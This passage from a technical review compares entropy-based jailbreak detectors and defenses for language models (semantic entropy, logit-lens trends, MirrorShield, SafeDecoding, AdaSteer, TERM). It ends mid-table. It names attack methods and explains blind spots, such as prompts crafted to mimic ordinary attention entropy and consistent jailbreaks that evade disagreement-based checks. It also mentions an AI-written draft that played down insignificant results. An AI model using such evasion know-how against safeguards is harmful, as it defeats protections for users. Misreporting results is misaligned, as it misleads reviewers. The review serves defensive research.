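The last column gives, in percentage points, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance that Shen and colleagues report. This is the largest difference that any threshold could produce between the shares of harmful and safe answers above it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold that caught 80% of the harmful answers would also flag at least 23% of the safe ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, such a threshold would flag about half of the safe answers. The means differ in all four models, but the two groups overlap a great deal.

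Average entropy also differs between models, so each model would need its own threshold. Safe answers from Qwen2.5-3B had nearly twice the average entropy of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and almost as much as harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

Shen and colleagues explain the gap much as Rubenbauer and colleagues do, arguing that safety training concentrates the model's probability on a few familiar refusals. When Shen's group sorted tokens by function, words that warned of harm had the lowest entropy and words that signalled willingness to help had the highest.

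That last finding is a problem for using the gap as a detector. Answers to harmless questions also contain signals of willingness to help, so they might look more like harmful answers than like refusals. The comparison between safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks doesn't address this. It shows that entropy can help distinguish refusal from compliance, but a keyword search or a second model can often do that from the text of the answer.

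Shen and colleagues use the gap for training instead. For each of 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, the model writes several answers, and the training rewards those with less entropy than the others. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average defense success rate from 84.3% to 99.1% on 20 types of jailbreak. The training needed no labeled answers because the most confident answer to prompts like these was usually a refusal, which a filter for general traffic can't rely on.

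### Several answers to the same prompt

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's complete answers differ in meaning. The defense asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy from the share of answers in each group. Researchers first used it to detect made-up facts, reasoning that a model making up an answer will give a different one each time.

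Using semantic entropy to detect jailbreaks assumes that a model will sometimes refuse a disguised request and sometimes answer it. If two of five responses are refusals, two comply and one hedges, the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is about 1.05 nats. The entropy is zero if all five are refusals, but also if all five give the harmful answer, or the same harmless answer to a harmless question.

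*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a test of semantic entropy for detecting harmful prompts, using Llama and Qwen models and prompts from JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Semantic entropy missed between 85% and 98% of the harmful prompts, and uniform refusals accounted for 73% to 97% of those misses. Simpler measures of how much the answers varied did better, and small changes to the settings altered the results considerably.

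The numbers from this test need independent confirmation. The test came from Trehan and Chopra's study of whether AI systems could carry out research, and it was the only one of four projects that the systems completed. AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, the experiments and the writing. The original hypothesis was that semantic entropy would work, but after the first results the system switched to studying why it failed. A person had to point out faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results that were played down in the first draft. The paper passed a code audit and was accepted by a conference that required AI systems as first authors, though three of the four reviews, including the only human one, were borderline. The method also differed from standard semantic entropy because it grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of checking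 whether each answer implied the other.

The miss rate, even if accurate, exaggerates the danger. When a model refuses the same request five times, the detector misses a harmful prompt, but the user receives nothing harmful. A check for refusals, like the one in SENTRY, would handle most of these cases. Missing a jailbreak that works every time is more serious. The detector is likely to miss it because the answers disagree less as an attack works better.

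*JailGuard* makes several variants of an input and flags it if the model's answers diverge. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines its errors on models that accept images as well as text. JailGuard missed attacks that drew similar harmful answers from every variant. It also missed cases where a refusal and a harmful answer shared the same opening, because its comparison method treated them as similar. It wrongly flagged some ambiguous but harmless inputs because the model interpreted them differently each time.

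*Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports a much better result with a modified signal. The researchers computed an entropy score from groups of answers, weighted it by safety, and trained a small neural network to estimate jailbreak risk from the language model's activations before the language model writes anything. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts, the AUROC was 0.989. The method needed about a hundredth of the computation of defenses that generate several answers.

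The safety weighting accounts for whether the answers were acceptable, which plain semantic entropy does not. The network also learns from activations, which can reveal the subject of a prompt, and the linear probes that Cunningham and colleagues tested work well without using entropy. The high AUROC is therefore good evidence that Yigit and colleagues' detector works on that model, but weak evidence that semantic entropy itself separates harmful prompts from benign ones.

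### Entropy in the middle layers

Nikolenko and colleagues look for a signal before the model has written anything. Normally only the last layer's activations reach the output weights, which turn them into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A technique called the logit lens applies those same output weights to an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W h)

Here h is the activation vector at one position in one layer, W is the matrix of output weights, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The result estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The estimate is rough because the output weights suit the last layer, and Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can distort predictions from earlier layers.

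They measure the entropy of this estimate at each position in the prompt, at eight evenly spaced layers including the first and last, in a single pass through the model. This gives a sequence of numbers for each layer. The main results come from a layer about 69% of the way up (layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). They chose this depth because it gave the best average results across the three models, so the figures for it may be somewhat optimistic.

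A sequence of entropies can yield a score in two ways. Level features, such as the mean or the maximum, describe how high the entropy is. Trend features describe whether it rises or falls as the prompt goes on. One of these is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of positions:

τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs

Suppose the entropies at five successive tokens are 5.0, 4.2, 4.6, 3.1 and 2.8 nats. The later value is lower in nine of the ten possible pairs, all except 4.2 and 4.6. Tau is therefore (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, a strong downward trend. The same values in reverse order give a tau of +0.8, although the mean is 3.94 in both cases.

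Another trend feature, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the direction associated with harmful prompts. If that direction is down, the sequence above scores 0.75, because three of its four steps go down.

Harmful prompts tend to show falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but rising entropy in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues describe the method as training-free, but they had to estimate the direction of this change for each model from a separate set of examples.

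The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the benign ones from UltraChat and WildJailbreak, which makes six pairs of datasets. A repeat of the test used JailbreakBench's benign prompts. All the AUROC figures below come from the layer at about 69% depth.

| Score and test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy, UltraChat against AdvBench | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
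| Kendall's tau, UltraChat against AdvBench | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Monotonicity, average of six pairs | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Monotonicity, average with JailbreakBench's benign prompts | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude from results like those in the first two rows that the useful signal is the trend of the entropy, and that its level is unreliable. Tau is steadier across the three models on that pair of datasets, but less steady across datasets. On Qwen, it drops to 0.541, hardly better than guessing, when StrongREJECT replaces AdvBench.

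Level features also look better in their results for other layers. Averaged over the six pairs, mean entropy at the last probed layer reaches 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, well above tau's 0.798 and 0.752 at the main layer. On Gemma, maximum entropy at the main layer scores 0.842, higher than either tau or monotonicity. One level feature, the average entropy over the opening stretch of the prompt, works on all three models at the main layer, scoring 0.775 on Llama (slightly below tau), 0.922 on Qwen and 0.828 on Gemma (both above tau). None of these layer-by-layer figures falls below 0.5, which suggests that each feature was scored in whichever direction favored it, but that could hardly lift a useless feature above 0.9. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, at the main layer, the mean and maximum over the whole prompt vary more from model to model than tau does, while some other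 level features separate the prompts about as well as tau or better.

### The reversal on hard benign prompts

The ranking is reversed in the last row of the table. On Llama, the average of 0.348 means that the benign prompt looks more harmful than the harmful one in about 65% of pairs. Against StrongREJECT, the figure is 0.090, so this happens in about 91% of pairs.

Reversing a score that is wrong 91% of the time would make it right 91% of the time, but the reversed score would fail on UltraChat, where the original worked. A filter receives routine and sensitive questions together, with nothing to indicate which direction to use.

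Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the collapse to overlap between the benign and harmful prompts. Many of JailbreakBench's benign prompts touch on crime or regulation, so the model may process them much as it processes harmful requests. One requests an email that asks a user for login credentials, which is arguably a phishing message. Another asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Overlap would explain a fall towards 0.5 but not a fall to 0.090, which requires the benign prompts to show the supposed sign of harm more strongly than the harmful ones do.

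Prompt length might explain it. The model has little context at the start of a text, and its predictions usually become more certain as context accumulates. The resulting drop in entropy takes up most of a short prompt, making tau strongly negative, whereas in a long prompt entropy then levels off and tau moves towards zero. The four JailbreakBench prompts that Nikolenko and colleagues examine individually are eight to eleven words long, with tau values between −0.64 and −0.69. Extreme values are also more likely to occur by chance in short prompts. If the entropies came in random order, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 over ten positions but only 0.07 over 100.

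On Llama, one of the level features, the maximum entropy at the first layer, gives an average AUROC of 0.930 over the six main pairs, before the model has done most of its processing. This score may also reflect little more than prompt length, because the maximum of a long list tends to be higher than that of a short one. Length is an incomplete explanation, though, because it doesn't account for the rising entropy in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with prompt length, vocabulary, topic and perplexity to future work, so we can't yet tell how much entropy adds beyond these.

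The results also may not carry over to jailbreaks, because most of the harmful prompts are plain requests. In a forum post about Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Hoffend (2025) reports that jailbreaks and plain harmful requests follow different paths through the model's layers. Hoffend also notes that role-play and extra wrapping text could cause this difference regardless of the request inside.

The WildJailbreak results hint at the same problem. WildJailbreak's benign prompts were easier to separate from the harmful prompts than UltraChat's were, with monotonicity reaching 1.000 on Qwen against both AdvBench and HarmBench. Because these benign prompts imitate jailbreaks, a score that detected disguise should have scored them like attacks. The score seems to respond to something that plain harmful requests have and elaborate prompts lack. Real jailbreaks are often elaborate too, so they might well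 score as benign.

The models are also an odd choice for studying jailbreaks. At least two of the three, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b, are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A base model has no trained refusal for a jailbreak to get around, so its entropy can't reflect a conflict with safety training. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that models with such training may behave differently. They did not check whether any of the prompts produced a harmful answer, or test prompts written to evade the score.

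They describe the work as a diagnosis of the signal, not a finished detector. They see the JailbreakBench result as a limit on where the signal applies, since most people send an assistant routine requests. In their view, the score is relative to a chosen set of benign prompts and does not detect harm in absolute terms. That set is the same for every prompt, so whoever chooses it also decides which harmless questions the score will get wrong.

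A test on matched prompts would distinguish between some of these explanations. Nikolenko and colleagues compared JailbreakBench's benign prompts with harmful prompts from other collections, not with their harmful counterparts in JailbreakBench, so differences in length and phrasing between the collections could account for part of the reversal.

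## Judging a prompt against harmless counterparts

Nikolenko and colleagues compare every prompt with the same benign examples, and their score fails when those examples are a poor match for the prompt. MirrorShield (Pu and colleagues, AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026) instead generates harmless texts for each prompt and uses them as its reference. *MirrorGuard* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version and has an appendix with details missing from the published text.

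Pu and colleagues argue that prompt filters, detectors that check the model's answers, and extra training of the model all fail because they rely on a fixed definition of what makes a prompt harmful. In their view, a prompt can be judged good or bad only by comparison with something else. In *MirrorGuard*, they based this idea on the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and judgments until they agree. The published version cites the theory of relativity instead, but the calculation is the same.

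The criticism of fixed criteria is too broad, since Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers perform well with one rule for every prompt. Making a reference for each prompt could still be an improvement, depending on how well the comparison works.

### Making the mirrors

Pu and colleagues call each harmless text a mirror. It has about the same length and grammar as the prompt but different content. The generator is based on T0, a language model with 11 billion parameters, which Pu and colleagues trained to write text under three constraints:

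- The length constraint gives a range of words.
- The syntax constraint gives a sequence of parts of speech or a diagram of the sentence's structure.
- The sentiment constraint requires a positive or neutral tone.

The training data contained 10,000 examples for each constraint, drawn from a large collection of web text. For the sentence "He makes a cake", the instruction is to write one to five words in the order pronoun, verb, determiner, noun. "She reads the book" would qualify.

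OpenAI's GPT-4o then compares each candidate with the prompt and marks each constraint as met or not. MirrorShield keeps the first five candidates that meet all three.

Sentiment is an odd substitute for safety, since a recipe for poison can have a neutral tone. Pu and colleagues consider it sufficient because the generator works from sentence patterns and doesn't preserve the prompt's meaning. GPT-4o's instructions also rule out harmful, offensive or ambiguous language, so MirrorShield still relies on a fixed idea of harm, which it applies to the mirrors instead of the prompt. GPT-4o also receives the original prompt during this check, so a developer could ask it directly whether the prompt is harmful, but Pu and colleagues don't compare MirrorShield with that option.

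Some jailbreaks are also hard to mirror. A random-looking suffix has no grammar to copy, and a role-play prompt can be hundreds of words long. Pu and colleagues do not report how often the generator fails to produce enough acceptable mirrors, or what MirrorShield does when it fails.

### From attention to a ratio

Pu and colleagues decided against comparing the model's answers to the prompt and the mirror, because answers about different subjects would differ anyway. They compare the model's attention weights as it reads each text. Several components called attention heads each produce their own weights, which add up to 1 for each token. MirrorShield averages the weights across heads and computes the entropy of the result:

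Hᵢ = −Σ āᵢⱼ log āᵢⱼ

Here āᵢⱼ is the average weight that token i gives to token j.

Pu and colleagues treat higher attention entropy as greater uncertainty, but it can also come from averaging heads that focus on different tokens. If one head puts all its weight on one token and a second head puts all its weight on another, each head has an entropy of zero, but the average of their weights has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

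MirrorShield combines the entropies in a ratio called relative input uncertainty, or RIU:

RIU = |H(l₁) − H(l₂)| / |H(p) − H(l₁)|

Here p is the prompt, and l₁ and l₂ are two of its mirrors. The numerator measures how much two harmless texts of this shape differ from each other, and the denominator measures how much the prompt differs from one of them. For a harmless prompt, Pu and colleagues expect these differences to be similar, so the ratio should be close to 1. A jailbreak should differ more from the mirror, which lowers the ratio. MirrorShield lets a prompt through if its ratio is above a threshold, and 0.80 worked best in their tests.

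MirrorShield compares a prompt's entropy with that of ordinary text with the same structure. Because the formula uses absolute differences, unusually low entropy makes a prompt as suspicious as unusually high entropy.

Some invented numbers show how the ratio behaves:

| Case | H(p) | H(l₁) | H(l₂) | RIU | Result at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | 2.22 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.83 | Passes |
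| Attack | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | Flagged |
| Same benign prompt, mirrors closer together | 2.22 | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.08 | Flagged |
| Same benign prompt, mirrors swapped | 2.22 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0.45 | Flagged |
| Same attack, mirrors further apart | 2.60 | 2.10 | 1.60 | 1.00 | Passes |

### How stable the ratio is

In the last three cases, only the mirrors have changed. When two mirrors have nearly equal entropies, almost any prompt looks suspicious. Even swapping the order of the mirrors changes the result for the benign prompt.

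These cases may not be rare. If the entropies of a benign prompt and its two mirrors were independent draws from the same bell curve, the ratio would fall below 1 half the time and below 0.80 about 42% of the time, however wide the curve is.

Pu and colleagues report a much better result. With Llama 2, a threshold of 0.80 correctly classified 97% of a set of 100 benign prompts and 100 jailbreaks, so it flagged at most six of the benign prompts. Something must have made the ratio steadier than we would expect from the formula.

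The likeliest explanation is that Pu and colleagues calculated the gaps differently. They also give a token-by-token version:

gap = (1/n) Σ |Hᵢ(p) − Hᵢ(l₁)|

This version compares the prompt and the mirror at each of n positions and averages the differences. Suppose one two-token mirror has entropies of 2.0 and 2.2, and another has 2.2 and 2.0. Both average 2.1, so the gap between their averages is zero, but the token-by-token gap is 0.2. Over a long text, the average of many such gaps should vary little from one harmless comparison to another, which would keep the ratio close to 1. The ratio would be less steady for short prompts. Pu and colleagues present both versions but don't say which they used in the experiments.

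In the same test, accuracy rose steadily as the threshold increased from 0.60 to 0.80 but dropped to 75% at 0.90. Raising the threshold can only flag more prompts, so the additional errors must all be benign prompts wrongly flagged as harmful. At least 44 of the 100 benign prompts must therefore have had ratios between 0.80 and 0.90.

A small shift in the ratios could therefore turn a handful of false alarms into dozens. Pu and colleagues chose the fixed threshold of 0.80 on the same 200 prompts they used to measure its accuracy, and they report no similar test for any other model.

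Pu and colleagues also measured the ratio on four models, using jailbreaks from four attack methods. The ratios were far below 1 for jailbreaks and consistently close to 1 for harmless texts. But those harmless texts were mirrors, which the generator had made to resemble one another. The 100 benign prompts are a fairer test, and their ratios were evidently lower.

### What happens to a flagged prompt

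When MirrorShield flags a prompt, it asks the model to simplify the prompt and consider whether it involves sensitive topics or contains redundant information. It then recalculates the ratio and repeats the process until the ratio rises above the threshold. In one illustration, the model eventually answers a role-play prompt about a detective with advice that stresses staying legal and safe. A false alarm therefore delays the answer and perhaps alters it slightly, which is better for the user than an outright refusal.

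The algorithm printed in *MirrorGuard* doesn't match this description. Its loop rewrites a prompt while the ratio is above the threshold, so it would rewrite the prompts that pass and answer the ones that fail. This is presumably a misprint, because the main text describes the opposite.

The algorithm has a more serious problem when it rechecks a prompt. It compares the simplified prompt with the original mirror, but simplifying usually shortens a text, so the two would usually differ in length. The token-by-token calculation needs equal lengths because it pairs up positions. Attention entropy also depends on length. Its maximum is about 3.0 nats for 20 tokens and 3.7 for 40, so a change in the ratio could result from the shorter text rather than a difference in harm.

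### Results against ten attacks

The main experiment used Llama 2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, all open models from 2023. The jailbreaks came from ten attack methods, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception and methods that split a request into pieces for the model to reassemble. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. According to the appendix of *MirrorGuard*, only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so an answer with clearly prohibited content that didn't fully carry out the request counted as a failed attack.

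The average success rates across the ten attacks were:

| Defense | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 73.4% | 72.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | 25.4% | 66.4% | 58.9% |
| ICD | 11.9% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| Paraphrase | 11.9% | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| Self-Reminder | 12.5% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 1.9% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| MirrorShield | 0.6% | 3.6% | 2.2% |

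Layer-AdvPatcher modifies particular layers of the model. ICD puts examples of refusals before the prompt, Paraphrase rewords the prompt, and Self-Reminder adds an instruction to answer responsibly. The perplexity filter stopped every GCG attack on all three models but did not change the success rates of the other nine attacks.

SafeDecoding came closest to MirrorShield. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, observed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, the openings of refusals, such as "Sorry", remain among the most likely first tokens. They trained a safer copy of the model on its own refusals to 36 harmful requests. For the first few tokens of an answer, SafeDecoding considers only tokens that both models rank highly, and adjusts their probabilities:

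P = p + α(p′ − p)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token, p′ is the safer copy's probability, and α is a constant. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the safer copy gives the reverse. With α at 0.8, "Sure" drops to 0.24 and "Sorry" rises to 0.66, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Xu and colleagues adjust only the opening of the answer and let the original model generate the rest alone, because earlier research found that getting a model to begin with agreement was enough to draw out a harmful answer.

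SafeDecoding treats all prompts the same way, without deciding whether each one is harmful. On Vicuna, it still achieved 93% of MirrorShield's reduction in attack success, so good protection against these ten attacks evidently didn't require mirrors or an entropy score.

The comparison includes only one fixed criterion for screening prompts, a perplexity filter, which was already known to miss readable jailbreaks. Pu and colleagues did not test a guard model or any other classifier trained on a written policy. Their results show that MirrorShield beats a perplexity filter by a wide margin, but not that fixed definitions of harm are the root cause of failure.

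MirrorShield matched or beat SafeDecoding against every attack on Llama 2 and Vicuna. On Mistral, SafeDecoding did slightly better against one of the ten attacks. Some of the differences are tiny. On Llama 2, for example, PAIR succeeded 0.4% of the time against SafeDecoding and 0.2% against MirrorShield, a difference of one prompt if the test used all 520 AdvBench requests.

Both defenses also reduced harmful answers to undisguised requests. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 such requests, undefended Vicuna gave a harmful answer 17.2% of the time. The rate dropped to 1.8% with SafeDecoding and 1.1% with MirrorShield.

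On undefended Llama 2, AutoDAN's success rate is 57.5% in *MirrorGuard* but 27.5% in the published version of the work. The rates for the other five attacks that appear in both versions are identical to three decimal places. A new run would probably have changed all of them slightly, and Pu and colleagues don't explain why only AutoDAN's changed.

### Which parts provide the protection

Pu and colleagues removed parts of MirrorShield one at a time and repeated six of the attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rates below are for PAIR and BaitAttack. BaitAttack comes from the same research group and was the most successful attack on all three undefended models.

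| Version | Llama 2, BaitAttack | Vicuna, PAIR | Vicuna, BaitAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 65.4% | 60.9% | 97.4% |
| Without the length constraint | 65.4% | 60.9% | 97.4% |
| Without the syntax constraint | 24.3% | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Without the sentiment constraint | 7.1% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Without repeated queries | 2.0% | 6.1% | 4.2% |
| Full MirrorShield | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Without the length constraint, the success rates for all six attacks on both models were exactly the same as with no defense. Pu and colleagues explain that the ratio requires texts with the same number of tokens. The calculation probably failed altogether when lengths differed, because a ratio that was only noisier would still have flagged some attacks by chance. This also makes it more likely that Pu and colleagues used the token-by-token version.

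The sentiment constraint mattered far less than syntax. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which rarely writes harmful text even without being asked for a pleasant tone. The protection therefore seems to come mostly from comparing the prompt with text of the same structure, and little from the sentiment constraint meant to make the mirrors safe.

Another test varied the number of candidate mirrors, using BaitAttack on Llama 2. The attack's success rate fell below 30% with four candidates and approached zero with five or more. The formula uses only two mirrors, and Pu and colleagues don't explain how the others contribute. Extra candidates may help by making it more likely that at least two pass GPT-4o's check.

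The repeated queries made only a small difference, and Pu and colleagues conclude that a single round of questioning can be enough. But they didn't test asking the model these questions for every prompt, whatever its ratio. Intention Analysis, which asks the model a similar question for every prompt, did very well in the tests by Gao and colleagues, so the questions could account for much of MirrorShield's success. The ratio would still be useful for deciding which prompts need the questions, since asking every time reduces speed and quality.

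### Ordinary requests and running time

Pu and colleagues measured helpfulness on 100 requests from AlpacaEval and 80 from VicunaEval, a similar set of ordinary requests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They also used a time ratio taken from Xu and colleagues, which divides the average time to generate a token with the defense by the average time without it. These are the results for Llama 2:

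| Defense | AlpacaEval win rate | VicunaEval win rate | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 92.5% | 1.00 |
| Perplexity filter | 61.7% | 70.3% | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase | 34.1% | 43.6% | 2.15 |
| SafeDecoding | 66.3% | 90.4% | 1.03 |
| MirrorShield | 68.6% | 91.2% | 1.06 |

MirrorShield lowered the win rate by about one percentage point on both sets. Its lead over SafeDecoding is too small to mean much, since the sampling error for 100 requests is nearly five points. The perplexity filter's drop suggests it blocked roughly a quarter of the VicunaEval requests. The filter that Jain and colleagues tested blocked far fewer everyday requests, so Pu and colleagues may have used a stricter threshold.

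The time ratio of 1.06 almost certainly leaves out the time spent making the mirrors, which a user would also have to wait for. To produce five mirrors for a 100-token prompt, the generator has to write at least 500 tokens, and it is larger than the 7-billion-parameter model it protects. GPT-4o must then check all the mirrors. Paraphrase, which rewrites the prompt, has a time ratio of 2.15, so MirrorShield could hardly write five texts for an extra 6%. *MirrorGuard* reports in its appendix that the ratio came from 10 harmful prompts per attack and 20 benign ones, but it defines the measure only as time per generated token.

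### Untested conditions

The helpfulness scores don't show how MirrorShield treats benign prompts that look dangerous, because neither set of requests was designed to include them. A harmless interactive fiction prompt might differ from its mirrors as much as a role-play jailbreak does, and Pu and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. It is therefore unclear whether the ratio responds to harm or to elaborate prompts in general.

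In *TERM*, which presents a more recent defense based on attention entropy, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) agree with Pu and colleagues that the raw level of attention entropy is unreliable, since harmless prompts can spread a model's attention widely while short or encoded attacks can concentrate it. They also found that attention entropy separates harmful from benign prompts better in some layers than in others, and that the best layers differ between models. Pu and colleagues don't say which layer they used, so another team would struggle to reproduce their ratios. Dang and colleagues cite MirrorShield but don't include it among the seven defenses they compare with their own, so their results provide no independent check of its performance.

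None of the ten attacks in Pu and colleagues' experiment was designed to defeat MirrorShield. An adaptive attacker would look for prompts whose attention entropy resembles that of ordinary text with the same length and grammar, and nobody has reported how difficult such prompts are to find. Some of the persuasive or fictional prompts that already pass a perplexity filter may also have ordinary attention entropy.

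Pu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in *MirrorGuard*, warning that the method may miss subtle manipulations that don't affect attention patterns. They also say they had yet to prove it works more generally, having tested it on only four open models and six attacks. The published version adds four attacks but has no section on limitations. Its main experiment still uses models from 2023, whose safety training may differ considerably from that of current models.

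## Judging a response against the prompt's own baseline

MirrorShield has to generate several harmless texts before it can judge a prompt. TERM (Target-free Entropy-guided Residual Modulation), developed by Dang and colleagues, avoids this step by using the prompt itself as the reference. It measures attention entropy while the model reads the prompt and again while the model writes the answer. It alters the model's internal computation at each token of the answer, more strongly when attention entropy has stayed above the prompt's own level. TERM doesn't classify prompts as harmful or benign, and it doesn't block any of them.

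"Target-free" distinguishes TERM from defenses that push a model's activations in a direction chosen in advance.

### Steering along fixed directions

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activation vector at one token in one layer, v is the direction of the push, and λ is its strength. To find a direction that leads to refusal, researchers can take the average activations for harmful requests the model refuses and subtract the average for those it answers. If λ is fixed, every prompt gets the same push. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaSteer* that the same strength is too weak for some jailbreaks and too strong for many benign prompts.

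AdaSteer, a defense by Zhao and colleagues, steers the model along two fixed directions and varies the strength for each prompt. One direction is for refusal, and the other separates benign requests from harmful ones among those the model answers. AdaSteer calculates the strength for each direction from the prompt's position along it, using a linear formula, λ = w × position + b. To fit each line, Zhao and colleagues tried different strengths on a set of prompts and found how much steering it took to change the model's response.

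The second direction, which pushes towards compliance, keeps AdaSteer from refusing many benign prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer pushed both GCG attacks and XSTest's benign prompts towards refusal by an average of 0.08, but it pushed the benign prompts much further towards compliance (0.32, compared with 0.01 for GCG). When Zhao and colleagues removed the push towards compliance, AdaSteer still stopped 91.6% of attacks, but compliance with hard benign prompts fell from 97.8% to 74.4%.

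The directions and lines are the same for every prompt, so AdaSteer has a static criterion with a variable response.

### A baseline taken from the prompt

Dang and colleagues doubt that one preset direction works for every attack. In their three-dimensional plots of Llama's activations, seven kinds of jailbreak occupy different regions, and some of them overlap with benign prompts. They acknowledge that such plots can't rule out a shared direction in the full activation space.

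An invented example shows why they also reject a fixed threshold for attention entropy. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a harmless essay question has an attention entropy of 0.80 and an encoded attack has 0.40. A threshold of 0.60 would flag the essay question and miss the attack, even if entropy rose to 0.55 while the model answered the attack. Comparing that answer with its own prompt would reveal the rise of 0.15.

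To put entropy on this scale, TERM divides it by the maximum possible value:

H = −(1/log K) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

K is the number of tokens that could receive attention, and pᵢ is the share that goes to token i. The division removes the direct effect of K on the maximum entropy, so texts of different lengths are easier to compare. TERM also computes entropy for each attention head before averaging, which avoids the extra entropy that MirrorShield can create by averaging the heads' weights first.

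The baseline is the average entropy over the last few tokens of the prompt, and it stays fixed while the model answers. TERM compares it with the average over the most recent tokens at each step:

Δₜ = Hₜ − H_base − δ

The margin δ allows for the small rises in entropy that occur in harmless answers. Subtracting the prompt's entropy from the answer's cancels any effect of language, style or length that raises both equally. The cancellation may fail when the prompt and answer differ in language or style, as they can in translated and encoded attacks. Attackers also have some control over the baseline because they write the prompt.

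### From a deviation to an intervention

TERM converts the deviation into an intervention in four steps:

vₜ = (1 − α)vₜ₋₁ + αΔₜ²

ηₜ = σ(κ(Δₜ/√vₜ − τ))

Cₜ = ρCₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)ηₜ

ωₜ = 1 − βCₜ, limited to the range from −1 to 1

The first line keeps a running average of squared deviations. The second divides the current deviation by the square root of that average, subtracts a threshold τ, and applies the sigmoid function σ to get an activation between 0 and 1. A small floor keeps the divisor above zero. The third line mixes the new activation with earlier ones, so C is high only if recent activations have been high.

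Each layer of the model normally adds an update to the vector that represents a token. The last line sets ω, which multiplies the update from one layer. If ω is 1, the layer works as usual, at 0.5 it adds half the update, at 0 it adds nothing, and at −1 it subtracts the update. On Llama-3.1-8B, TERM applies ω in layer 12 of 32, for the most recent tokens only.

TERM never makes the update larger, because ω stays between −1 and 1. However, a full reversal still moves the layer's output by twice the size of the original update.

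### The first few tokens

The running average v starts at zero, so at the first step it contains only the current deviation, and v₁ = αΔ₁². For any positive deviation above the numerical floor, the scaled value is therefore

Δ₁/√(αΔ₁²) = 1/√α

Scaling cancels out the size of the deviation in the first reading. With the reference setting of α = 0.08, deviations of 0.02 and 0.20 both become 3.54, so the scaled reading shows only whether entropy rose. This helps explain why TERM needs accumulation. It has to check whether the rise continues to tell a sustained change from a brief fluctuation.

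Accumulation with ρ = 0.5 halves the effect of the first activation on C, but this weakens the first intervention only if β is small. With β = 2, a C of 0.5 would give an ω of 0, and TERM would skip the layer's update. With the reference setting of β = 9, any C of at least 0.22 gives a full reversal.

The invented example below uses all the reference settings, including τ = 0.3 and κ = 20. The baseline is 0.60 and the margin is 0.01. Entropy rises slightly at the first step and then falls back.

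| Step | Entropy | Deviation | Scaled deviation | Activation | C | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.01 | −1.63 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | −0.02 | −2.45 | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.01 | −1.20 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.01 | −1.18 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

One small rise causes two full reversals, and the layer still hasn't returned to normal by the fifth step. Without accumulation, ω would be −1 at the first step and about 1 from then on. At these settings, accumulation prolongs the intervention rather than softening it. Dang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that accumulation doesn't guarantee a weak first intervention.

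At the first step, the model has not written anything, so the "current" entropy also comes from the end of the prompt. In one experiment, the baseline covers the last 16 prompt tokens and the current value covers the last eight. A slight difference between these two windows could trigger a full reversal before the first word of the answer. This could matter a great deal, because the opening of an answer often determines whether the model refuses.

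### Results on the main three models

Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven kinds of attack, including GCG, AutoDAN, translated prompts and an encoding attack called Cipher. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest, another set of harmless prompts with alarming words. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks stopped, followed by the percentage of benign prompts refused.

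| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
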